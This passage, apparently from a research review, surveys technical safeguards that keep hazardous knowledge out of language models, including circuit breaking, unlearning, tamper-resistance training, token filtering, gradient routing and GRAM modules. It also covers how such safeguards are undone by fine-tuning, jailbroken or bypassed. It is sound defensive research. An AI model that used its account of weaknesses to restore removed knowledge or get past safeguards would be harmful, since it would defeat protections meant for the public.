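Circuit breaking, which also dates from 2024, has a retain loss like RMU's but a different forget loss. It doesn't choose a random point for the activations to move to. It only requires them to point somewhere other than where the original model's activations pointed. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

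forget loss = average over forget tokens *t* of max(0, cos(*M*(*t*), *M*₀(*t*)))

Once the angle reaches 90 degrees the loss is zero, and training leaves that token alone.

Circuit breaking is named for its purpose, which is to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. Unlike refusal training, it targets the internal state that goes with harmful content, whatever wording led to it. This probably explains why, in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it worked when hazardous text was supplied in the prompt, while filtering did not. But the knowledge remains in the weights, so further training can undo circuit breaking fairly easily.

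### Redirecting activations while the model runs

Turani and colleagues' 2026 method, GUARD-IT, changes a model's activations but not its weights. Before deployment, the system groups the documents to be forgotten by topic and records each group's average activations at one early layer. When a question arrives, a small separate model compares it with the groups. If the question is close enough to one, the system rotates the main model's activations away from that group's direction without changing their length. Other questions pass through unchanged.

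With Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU lowered the same scores to 28.20% and 57.50%. The cybersecurity difference between the two methods could be chance, since with 1,987 questions each score is uncertain by about two points. The practical advantages are clearer. Preparing the system for the fictional authors took about one to eleven minutes on one chip, and an operator can inspect, correct or reverse each unlearning request.

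The weak point is the comparison that determines when the method acts. In the tests with fictional authors, it flagged 86% of the questions it should have, and 74% when the researchers disguised them. The unmodified model answered the rest.

Turani and colleagues argue that their method is more than a guardrail. When they kept the same detector but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse, the model still gave the forgotten answers a high probability internally. The redirection lowered that probability, which matters for a closed service that exposes those probabilities. Like other safeguards outside the weights, though, the method can't protect an open-weight release, as they acknowledge. The stored activations also need protection because they come from the forget set.

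Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model's weights and add a rule for refusing questions. They use a quantity called free energy, computed from the model's raw scores for every possible next word, which is low when the model has a confident answer and high when it would pick words more or less at random. Fine-tuning raises the energy on the forget set, and the finished system refuses any question whose energy is above a threshold. Users get a coherent refusal instead of the gibberish that gradient ascent might have produced. Across three unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP, Yang and colleagues report average gains over earlier methods of about 25% with Llama models and 33% with Qwen models.

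### Suppression and removal

A model that scores 25% on WMDP after unlearning, which is chance level, may have lost the knowledge (removal) or may still hold it but no longer express it (suppression). The score could be the same in either case. RMU, for example, could produce a score near chance by garbling the activations passed between two layers, while leaving most of the relevant weights unchanged.

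Lee and colleagues used harmless skills to show that a model can appear to have forgotten something and still relearn it quickly. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on only the English text, as if the Korean had been perfectly filtered out. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly in both languages. Judged by its outputs, the first model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

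This is stronger evidence than another failure of a particular method would be, because no method based on outputs could do better than match the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself. All three models had the same outputs, so the difference must lie in what the first model's weights still held.

Further training after unlearning often brings suppressed knowledge back, sometimes even when the new text is harmless and unrelated to the subject, according to research reviewed in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026). A hospital that downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it on its own records might restore some of the hazardous knowledge without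 intending to or noticing. A company running a closed model can avoid this by making unlearning the last step before release and testing the model again after any later change.

Pan and Wang's experiments suggest that suppression is not good enough even for a closed service, where users see only the outputs. Models that scored at chance on single questions after gradient ascent or NPO often did much better in an ordinary conversation. RMU held up better, but partly because the model had become less responsive to what the user said. Pan and Wang call this rigidity, and doubt that it reflects deeper removal of the knowledge.

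Barez and colleagues list five things to check after unlearning: whether the forgetting extends to other wordings, whether harmless abilities survive, how much computing the method needs, whether it withstands attacks, and how hard the knowledge is to relearn. The usual pair of scores, WMDP and MMLU, measures the second fairly well and the first only in part, and leaves out the other three.

### Training for tamper resistance

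One response is tamper-resistance training, in which the developer edits the model so that later fine-tuning is less able to restore the knowledge. Some methods simulate that fine-tuning during the edit and adjust the weights to make it less effective. Others work indirectly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights where small changes have little effect on the model's behaviour. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forget set, so that later training has less to build on.

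*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) explains why ordinary unlearning is not enough. Training uses gradients to determine how to adjust each of a model's weights. Two models can give identical answers but have very different gradients, so one can learn a subject quickly and the other slowly. A developer could directly penalise large gradients on hazardous text, but this requires calculating how the gradients themselves change, which takes a lot of computing.

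Gradient sealing is a cheaper way to get a similar effect. Many modern models contain gates, small components that control how much of a signal passes through. When a gate's input is strongly negative, its output hardly responds to changes, so very little gradient passes through it. The method works in three stages:

1. Briefly train a disposable copy of the model on the forget set.
2. Find the gates whose inputs rose most in the copy, and discard the copy.
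3. Return to the original model and push the inputs of those gates down, while also applying the usual suppression and retention losses.

The table shows Zephyr-7B's scores on WMDP after the researchers used unlearning on the hazardous subjects and then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 65.4% | 43.8% |
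| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| RepNoise | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| NPO with SAM | 38.5% | 35.6% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing has the lowest score in both subjects, but it leads the best older method by less than a point in each, too little to show that it is better. RepNoise and SAM, both designed to resist retraining, did no better than plain RMU. Every method did well partly because the retraining was far shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. When Lee and colleagues tested RepNoise and SAM on harmless skills, both weakened considerably with more retraining.

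Another test used facts about fictional authors that the model had never learned, and the aim was to make them hard to teach. Without any defence, further training raised a measure of how much the largest model, which had 9 billion weights, could reproduce to 91%. Gradient sealing held this to 45% when the defender had prepared with exactly the same facts as the attacker later used. When the defender had different facts about the same authors, the figure was 93%, so the defence gave no protection, though it did somewhat better with most of the smaller models. The more basic difficulty is that a developer releasing a model can't know which documents other people will train it on, so the test with different facts is much closer to real conditions.

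The word "sealing" is also too strong. In the one model where the researchers measured the effect, the method reduced the selected gates' responsiveness by about 24% on text the model was supposed to forget and 11% on text it was supposed to retain.

Tamper-resistance training requires extra computing and somewhat reduces a model's general ability, and it may protect only against the kinds of retraining the developer prepared for. It can still be worthwhile if it makes casual misuse harder. But a developer would need to test it against much longer retraining, and against retraining on data not used to build the defence, before relying on it for an open-weight release.

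### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one's outputs

Lee and colleagues' third model suggests that if the problem is what remains in the old weights, the developer can instead train new ones. The developer first applies unlearning in the usual way, then uses general text to distil the unlearned model into a new one that starts from random weights. The new model learns little of the unwanted skill because the unlearned model's predictions no longer show it.

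Distillation after unlearning worked well with Korean and with arithmetic. For all three unlearning methods, the distilled model relearned the skill much more slowly than the model that had only undergone unlearning. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. However, the result depends on how well the initial unlearning works. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's predictions on the data to be forgotten as uncertain as possible. Distillation was also less effective after RMU.

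Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They called this method UNDO. The new model's starting weights are

(1 − *s*) × unlearned weights + *s* × *b* × random noise

where *s*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and *b* sets the strength of the noise. With *s* at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the new model starts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher *s* makes the forgotten skill harder to restore but the repair longer, so a developer can choose how much durability to pay for.

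At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much computing. That is a modest saving for a company that would otherwise have to repeat a very large training run. The reduction in labelling may matter more, since only 0.01% of the data needed labels. For companies that already distil their models into smaller ones, unlearning the large model first adds very little computing.

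The results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It made WMDP knowledge harder to restore but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. They expect a company with more computing to do better. That is plausible, but more computing won't change the fact that hazardous and ordinary biology are also much harder to separate than Korean and English.

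Distillation also passes on general reasoning ability, so the new model, like a filtered one, may still be able to use hazardous facts that someone supplies.

### What a forget set can't specify

Some difficulties would remain even if a method permanently removed everything in the forget set. Barez and colleagues argue that a capable model may rebuild a lost ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. A model that has forgotten one way of making a dangerous substance might work out another from general chemistry, possibly one that nobody thought to test for. The developer could remove more chemistry, but that would make the model less useful. As with filtering, the small models in most experiments are too weak to test this prediction.

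Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace the problem to a mistaken comparison between models and databases. Strictly speaking, removing data from a model means retraining it without particular documents. That works for a named paper on virus design, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a general pattern that a model can learn from many texts, even if none of them is hazardous. Nobody can write a complete list of what to delete.

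Removing documents from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce similar content. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from an image model's training data, and the model might still draw something that looks like him, because generative models combine what they have learned in new ways. Suppressing outputs is also limited, because an answer that is harmless when given to one person may help another cause harm, and no technical method can foresee how people will use it.

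These arguments mean that unlearning cannot offer a guarantee, which matters a great deal in the privacy and copyright disputes that Bogen and colleagues mostly have in mind. They matter less for a safeguard that only has to make misuse harder, especially on a closed service with other protections. For an open-weight model, whether the safeguard is worth having depends largely on whether it removes the knowledge or only suppresses it.

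Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning can interfere with a model's other protections, and that the performance losses from several safety techniques can add up. A developer who unlearns a subject late in the process should therefore test the model's refusals again, including on subjects outside the forget set.

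## Masking hazardous text and storing hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering whole documents has two problems that a better classifier would not fix. It discards harmless text that appears in the same document as hazardous passages. It also produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a vaccine laboratory gets the same model as everyone else, with the same gaps in virology. To address the first problem, researchers have filtered individual words. To address the second, they have trained models to keep hazardous knowledge in weights that the developer can remove.

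### Filtering words instead of documents

Token filtering marks the hazardous tokens inside a document and leaves the rest in the training data. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026). In 2019 Radford and others had found that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from sentences quoted in its English training documents, which suggested that short passages matter. A document filter could have prevented GPT-2 from learning that French only by deleting every English page that quoted the language.

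Rathi and Radford compared two ways of treating the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the sentences readable, but the model may still learn something about a marked word from the text around it. Removal adds a second step to loss masking by replacing each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the token, but this leaves gaps in the sentences.

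The experiments tried to remove the models' knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping their knowledge of biology. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous ability worth measuring.

Labelling individual words by hand would take far too long, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them tied to a recognisable subject. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated even one medical feature, so it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". The researchers used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or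 computer security.

When the researchers matched the two kinds of filter for how much medicine they removed, the models trained with token filtering were better at biology. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but lost only a little ability in biology and none in more distant subjects. Their written answers to health questions, graded by Claude, were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, and one model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

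The document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.94) than the token classifier (0.89). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because one was measured on documents and the other on tokens, but a developer who chose by F1 would again have picked the worse filter.

Medicine is probably easier to separate than weapons-related biology, because it is a large subject with its own vocabulary. A hazardous passage in a virology paper may use much the same words as a harmless one.

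### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The most quoted result of the experiment is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine. It compares the computation that went into the filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Among the 1.8-billion-weight models, the one trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 0.014% as much compute, a slowdown of over 7,000 times. With document filtering, the figure was about 3%, a slowdown of about 30 times.

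The gap in ability is smaller than these factors suggest. A model's predictions improve slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in prediction error can correspond to a very large difference in compute. The largest model in the study also used only about 100 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would probably be smaller than any model tested, in which case the figure depends on extending a curve beyond the data. The finding that token filtering works better than document filtering is more reliable than the size of the advantage, because it held at every model size.

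The filtered models resisted better than a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations, when someone tried to put the medical knowledge back, but the advantage was roughly tenfold at best. The 7,000-fold figure does not measure the effort needed to restore that knowledge.

Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, and the first few errors did the most harm. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn what it needs from the remaining text, though general performance suffers. However, token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. That would help with weapons-related text, because an expert can judge a paper more easily than each word in it.

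### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Filtering toxic text out of training data can make a model worse at refusing toxic requests, so filtering out a subject might also make it harder to teach a model to decline questions about that subject.

Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had learned to refuse in general.

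The researchers suggest that a filtered model only needs to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text to learn when to refuse. This is easier than judging whether a request is toxic, because a toxic request may consist entirely of familiar words. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out two subjects could therefore probably train the model to refuse requests about both, but would struggle to make it follow different rules for each.

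This result is useful for closed services because it means filtering and refusals can work together. Token filtering still shares the second fault of document filters, which is that everyone gets the same model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could teach the missing material to a separate copy for trusted users. That would be much cheaper than a second pretraining run, but the developer would then have to maintain two models.

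### Sending hazardous text to designated weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed leaving the hazardous text in the training data and limiting which weights can learn from it. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a switch to the usual gradient update for each weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × *m* × gradient

Here *m* is 1 if training on this text can change this weight and 0 if it cannot. In ordinary training, *m* is 1 for every text and every weight. If hazardous text can change only a designated set of weights, the hazardous knowledge should collect in those weights, which the developer can delete when training ends.

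Cloud and colleagues argue for routing hazardous text rather than simply filtering it out because routing still works when many of the labels are missing. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a designated place in a model. After training, that place also responded to words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

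Their explanation is that routing the labelled text creates features in the designated weights that are useful for the whole subject. When the model trains on unlabelled text about the same subject, those features help predict it, leaving less error for the other weights to correct. The other weights therefore learn less about the subject.

Early experiments were promising but had drawbacks. In a small model trained on children's stories, routing removed a theme more thoroughly than filtering when labels were incomplete, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. With complete labels, filtering was harder to undo than routing. In a virology test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, deleting the designated weights at first harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of hazard-related biology papers. After a short round of repair, the model predicted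 ordinary text almost as well as before and the biology papers noticeably worse.

Choosing where a model will store hazardous knowledge before training starts avoids having to find the relevant weights afterwards. Finding them afterwards would be more convenient, since it would work on existing models, but *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested two ways of locating the neurons that store memorised passages and found that neither worked well on ordinary text. The paper attributes this to models learning typical passages and general language skills at the same time and through much the same mechanisms.

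### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Text | Weights that help predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | All | Removable weights only |
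| Labelled as harmless | All except the removable weights | All except the removable weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Under the rule for harmless text, the rest of the model learns to work without the removable weights. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero. The original version of gradient routing blocked the signals passing between layers, which disturbed learning elsewhere in the model and still let some hazardous knowledge form outside the removable weights. The newer method blocks only the resulting changes to the weights.

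To measure how well it tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

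In the largest model tested, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage was lower in larger models than in smaller ones. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn from all of it in the usual way.

To find out why, they switched off all the masking and found that Spanish text produced proportionally larger changes in the removable weights than in the others. This is direct evidence for absorption, which had previously been a conjecture.

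Two features of the test make the method look more effective than it may be in practice. Spanish and English share little vocabulary, so they are easier to separate than hazardous and ordinary biology would be. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document, such as scanned reports or papers in another language. If those documents don't resemble the labelled ones, the knowledge in them may not end up in the removable weights.

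A second experiment was closer to real conditions. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. They compared selective masking with a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. Selective masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. Articles on medicine contain a lot of biology, and the method apparently diverted some of it into the removable weights while the rest of the model learned the medicine.

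Reaching the same general ability took about 5 or 6% more compute. Restoring the biology knowledge was about as hard as in the strictly filtered model, and far harder than in a model treated with RMU.

### One module for each subject

The same approach can fix the second fault of document filters by giving each hazardous subject its own removable part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), developed by the research company AE Studio with Anthropic.

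GRAM adds a few extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one per subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module and the general weights both help to predict it. The module always learns from the text, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Freezing the general weights more often would isolate virology better but make the model worse at it with the module switched on. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the general weights work with or without it.

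The main experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised software. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations. An ordinary user might get the model with all four modules off, while a vetted virology laboratory might get it with the virology module on. With filtering, the developer would need 16 training runs to offer the same options.

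### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most of their results as compute ratios. The comparison is with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text:

compute ratio = training steps the baseline needed to predict the subject as well as this model does / training steps the baseline needed to reach its own final performance

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the finished baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means it does only as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The ideal is 1 for every subject the developer keeps and 0 for every subject they remove.

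In one example, a small model was trained on children's stories sorted by topic. With the module for "Alien Encounters" on, the model predicted those stories almost exactly as well as the baseline, with a ratio of 0.99. The module for "A Deadline or Time Limit" was off, and the ratio for that topic was 0.61, meaning that the model predicted those stories as well as the baseline had 61% of the way through its training. A separate model that had never trained on stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65.

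Most of what helps the model predict a children's story is ordinary language, which it learned from the other topics and which no method could remove without ruining the model. The 0.61 therefore does not mean that the model kept 61% of its knowledge of deadlines. The filtered model's 0.65 is a better comparison than zero, and GRAM matched it.

GRAM's compute ratio of 0.61 and the token-filtering study's compute slowdown of 7,000 cannot be compared directly, though both translate prediction error into compute. The ratio compares a model with earlier points in its own training run, while the slowdown compares separate models of different sizes. The subjects also differ in how much a model can learn about them from general text.

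### GRAM compared with filtering and unlearning

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of the four subjects. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately filtered models, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and LoRA. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of add-on weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In this experiment, the add-ons taught each hazardous subject to a model trained only on general text.

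GRAM performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to cover the five configurations in this comparison, while GRAM needed one. Attempts to restore the removed knowledge undid most of MaxEnt's effect, but GRAM resisted them about as well as filtering did.

LoRA did just as well in this comparison, which weakens the case for GRAM because LoRA is simpler and many developers already use it. GRAM was better in two other tests. In the first, GRAM kept its performance in every subject with all four modules switched on, whereas combining four LoRA add-ons made the model worse at all of them. In the second, the researchers hid half the labels. The average compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA, so GRAM removed much more. Filtering treated the unlabelled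 text as general text, so the model learned the subjects from it, while GRAM's modules absorbed a good part of it.

GRAM's strongest advantage is its result with missing labels, because no developer has complete labels for a real pretraining collection. The caveat about the Spanish test also applies to this result. The researchers say they still need to study label errors that are not random.

Adding more modules has modest drawbacks. In a test on the children's stories with between 4 and 20 removable topics, performance on the topics the model kept stayed near the baseline, but the compute ratio on general stories was only about 0.88. Isolation also weakened slightly as the number of topics grew.

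*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) takes the division much further by giving individual sources, such as Wikipedia articles, their own removable neurons. The method works well on facts that appear in only one source. When the neurons assigned to different sources overlap more, a little of the knowledge leaks into the shared weights.

Gradient routing can remove unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues had already used it in reinforcement learning, with a simple agent that moved around a small grid. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning with language models, including one with 8 billion weights.

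### Whether removal holds up in larger models

Filtering removes more of the targeted knowledge from larger language models, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Rathi and Radford found this whether they filtered tokens or documents. Roland and colleagues found the same with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at each size.

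The explanation is probably much the same as for protein models. A small model gets better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning general language, which it can learn from any text. More of a large model's improvement comes from facts found only in virology papers.

The trend is encouraging, but the measure is relative. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, and the absolute level matters more to a developer worried about what a model can do. The researchers also trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result for the subject it kept did not fit the trend at 5 billion weights, which they attributed to poorly chosen settings.

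Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could also reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. None of these experiments used models large enough to show whether this would happen.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Gradient routing has to start with pretraining, so developers can't use it on an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, October 2026) describes REX, a method intended to move hazardous knowledge after pretraining in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models tested, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, have 256 experts per layer and use eight at a time.

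REX proceeds in four steps:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses much more than general text does, copy them, and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model further, so that hazardous text changes only the copies and general text has to manage without them.
3. Delete the copies to make the public version, and store them for the full version.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

The table shows the results for biology. The full version is the cleaned model with the copied experts put back.

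| Model | WMDP biology, original | WMDP biology, full version | WMDP biology, public version | MMLU, original | MMLU, public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 68.7% |

Restoring eight experts per layer in Qwen3.5 raised its biology score by 48 points, so those experts hold much of the model's biology knowledge. Deleting the same number of experts at random from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score.

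"Relocating" is too strong a word, because much of the knowledge also stayed where it was. Deleting the experts lowered Qwen3.5's score only to 62.9%, and the remaining drop came from a round of RMU. Used on its own, RMU lowered the score to 41.6%. RMU suppresses knowledge more than it removes it, so the public version probably still contains much of the hazardous biology.

The damage to general ability is also larger than the paper's summary suggests. The public version of Qwen3.5, which has the experts removed, scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than three points because they compare the public version with the full version, which keeps the experts. Across the three models, most of the loss was in biology and health subjects. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores less, but it cut Gemma 4's score on a test of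 school mathematics from 71% to 54%. Later fine-tuning restored most of the lost mathematics score.

REX held up better than unlearning under ordinary fine-tuning on instructions unrelated to biology. Qwen3.5's biology score rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the same model after RMU. However, the researchers restored the hazardous experts before this fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned. A company can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the experts. When the researchers fine-tuned the public version, the three models scored between 56% and 65%. These scores are more relevant to an open-weight release, and they are still lower than RMU's but well above what a model could score by always picking the longest answer.

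### Limits of removable parts

Except for REX, the experiments used models that are small by current standards, and nearly all measured how well a model predicts text. Prediction error usually correlates with ability, but it doesn't measure whether a model would help someone complete a dangerous task. The medical exams in the token-filtering study and the WMDP scores for REX are somewhat closer to measuring that, but they still test knowledge.

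Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has yet shown that GRAM's separation of hazardous knowledge survives post-training, which could spread that knowledge back into the general weights or strengthen the separation. GRAM would also make an already complicated training process harder to run.

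A model with removable parts needs more protection than a filtered one. Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model, whereas GRAM trains modules to hold it. A thief who stole the complete weights would get all of those modules. Before releasing the weights openly, the developer could delete them. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned this kind of modular training as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer.

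As with filtering, people can still give the model the missing information, and Shilov and colleagues expect their models to have this weakness too. One reader of the GRAM announcement by Roland and colleagues argued that an attacker would at least need more computation to make a model read millions of tokens of virology first. The extra computation would not delay a well-funded user of an open-weight model for long.

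The most basic limit, shared with filtering and unlearning, is that some hazardous knowledge may be inseparable from ordinary science. Cloud and colleagues hoped routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily damage others that depend on the same knowledge.

The experiments so far give that hope only limited support. GRAM's modules cover whole fields such as virology and nuclear physics, and REX removed much ordinary biology along with the hazardous part. A developer using either method would still have to withhold useful science from most users but, unlike with filtering, could restore it for some of them without training another model.

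## Using hazardous data to build and test safeguards under controlled access

Filters, unlearning and removable modules all require experts to decide which material is hazardous, and they can't do that without collecting examples. Developers need more examples to test whether the safeguards work. The resulting collection is itself a security risk, so whoever keeps it has to decide who may see it.

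### What safeguards need

Classifiers learn from labelled examples of both hazardous and harmless content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, defining both categories helps a classifier learn the boundary between them. The most useful harmless examples are probably those near the boundary, such as a vaccine paper that shares most of its vocabulary with a hazardous one. Some classifiers, called probes, take a model's activations as input instead of its words. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model, so they need to keep the examples after the first probe works.

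Unlearning requires a forget set, and testing requires hard questions with reliable answers. Almost every current model can answer easy questions, so they do little to show which models are more dangerous.

Any of these collections would be more useful to an attacker than the same facts scattered across the internet. A forget set gathers reading material that experts have already checked. A labelled collection shows what specialists consider acceptable and what they consider hazardous. Hard questions with answers could teach a person or train a model.

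Test results can be sensitive even without the questions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website run by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how well the safeguards of 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, but a malicious reader could still use the rankings to pick a model with weak safeguards.

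This risk is real but probably small. The reseller in Anthropic's misuse report had evidently worked out for itself which competitor's model would answer the requests that Claude refused. Public scores also put pressure on developers with weak safeguards to improve them. The risk grows relative to this benefit when a report explains which subjects a model will discuss or which wording got past its safeguards, because an attacker then learns how to misuse a model as well as which one to choose.

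### Substitutes for an open collection

Developers and testers try to avoid sharing hazardous material openly, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

| Substitute | Example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions on related subjects | WMDP | Certainty that the score reflects hazardous knowledge, or that the model hasn't seen the questions |
| Synthetic examples | Requests written by a language model | Realism, since real requests are messier |
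| Written descriptions of forbidden content | Rules that a classifier's developer turns into examples | Accuracy in borderline cases |
| Gated datasets | The WMDP biology forget set | Speed, and the chance for most outsiders to check the work |

Public test questions become less informative over time because they end up in training data. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. A model may do well on familiar questions without having the general ability they are meant to measure.

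A test can be new to the model without being hazardous. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two tests that avoid hazardous material. In one, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, then asked its models to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. In the other, the model planned work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Such tests protect hazardous information well, but 21 results are too few for a precise score, and skill with a harmless organism may not carry over to a dangerous one.

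Synthetic examples are cheap to produce and expose nobody's private conversations, but they may not represent real text well. Chen and colleagues suspected this problem when the classifier that performed best on synthetic documents made their finished filter worse. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a new test of 600 chemistry questions and avoids relying on synthetic prompts because they can fail to capture how people really ask about chemistry. Chemists wrote the questions so that each could come from either an honest researcher or someone planning harm.

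A written description can replace many of the examples needed to train a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for which a language model writes training examples based on a "constitution", a document that sets out what is permitted and what is restricted. These rules are also easier to revise than thousands of labels. The resulting classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any question.

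However, a language model has to interpret the rules, and DualChem gives some reason to doubt its judgement. When Sehwag's team asked models to rate how serious a dual-use question was, the models' ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. A model that writes training examples from a constitution might therefore misclassify some borderline cases.

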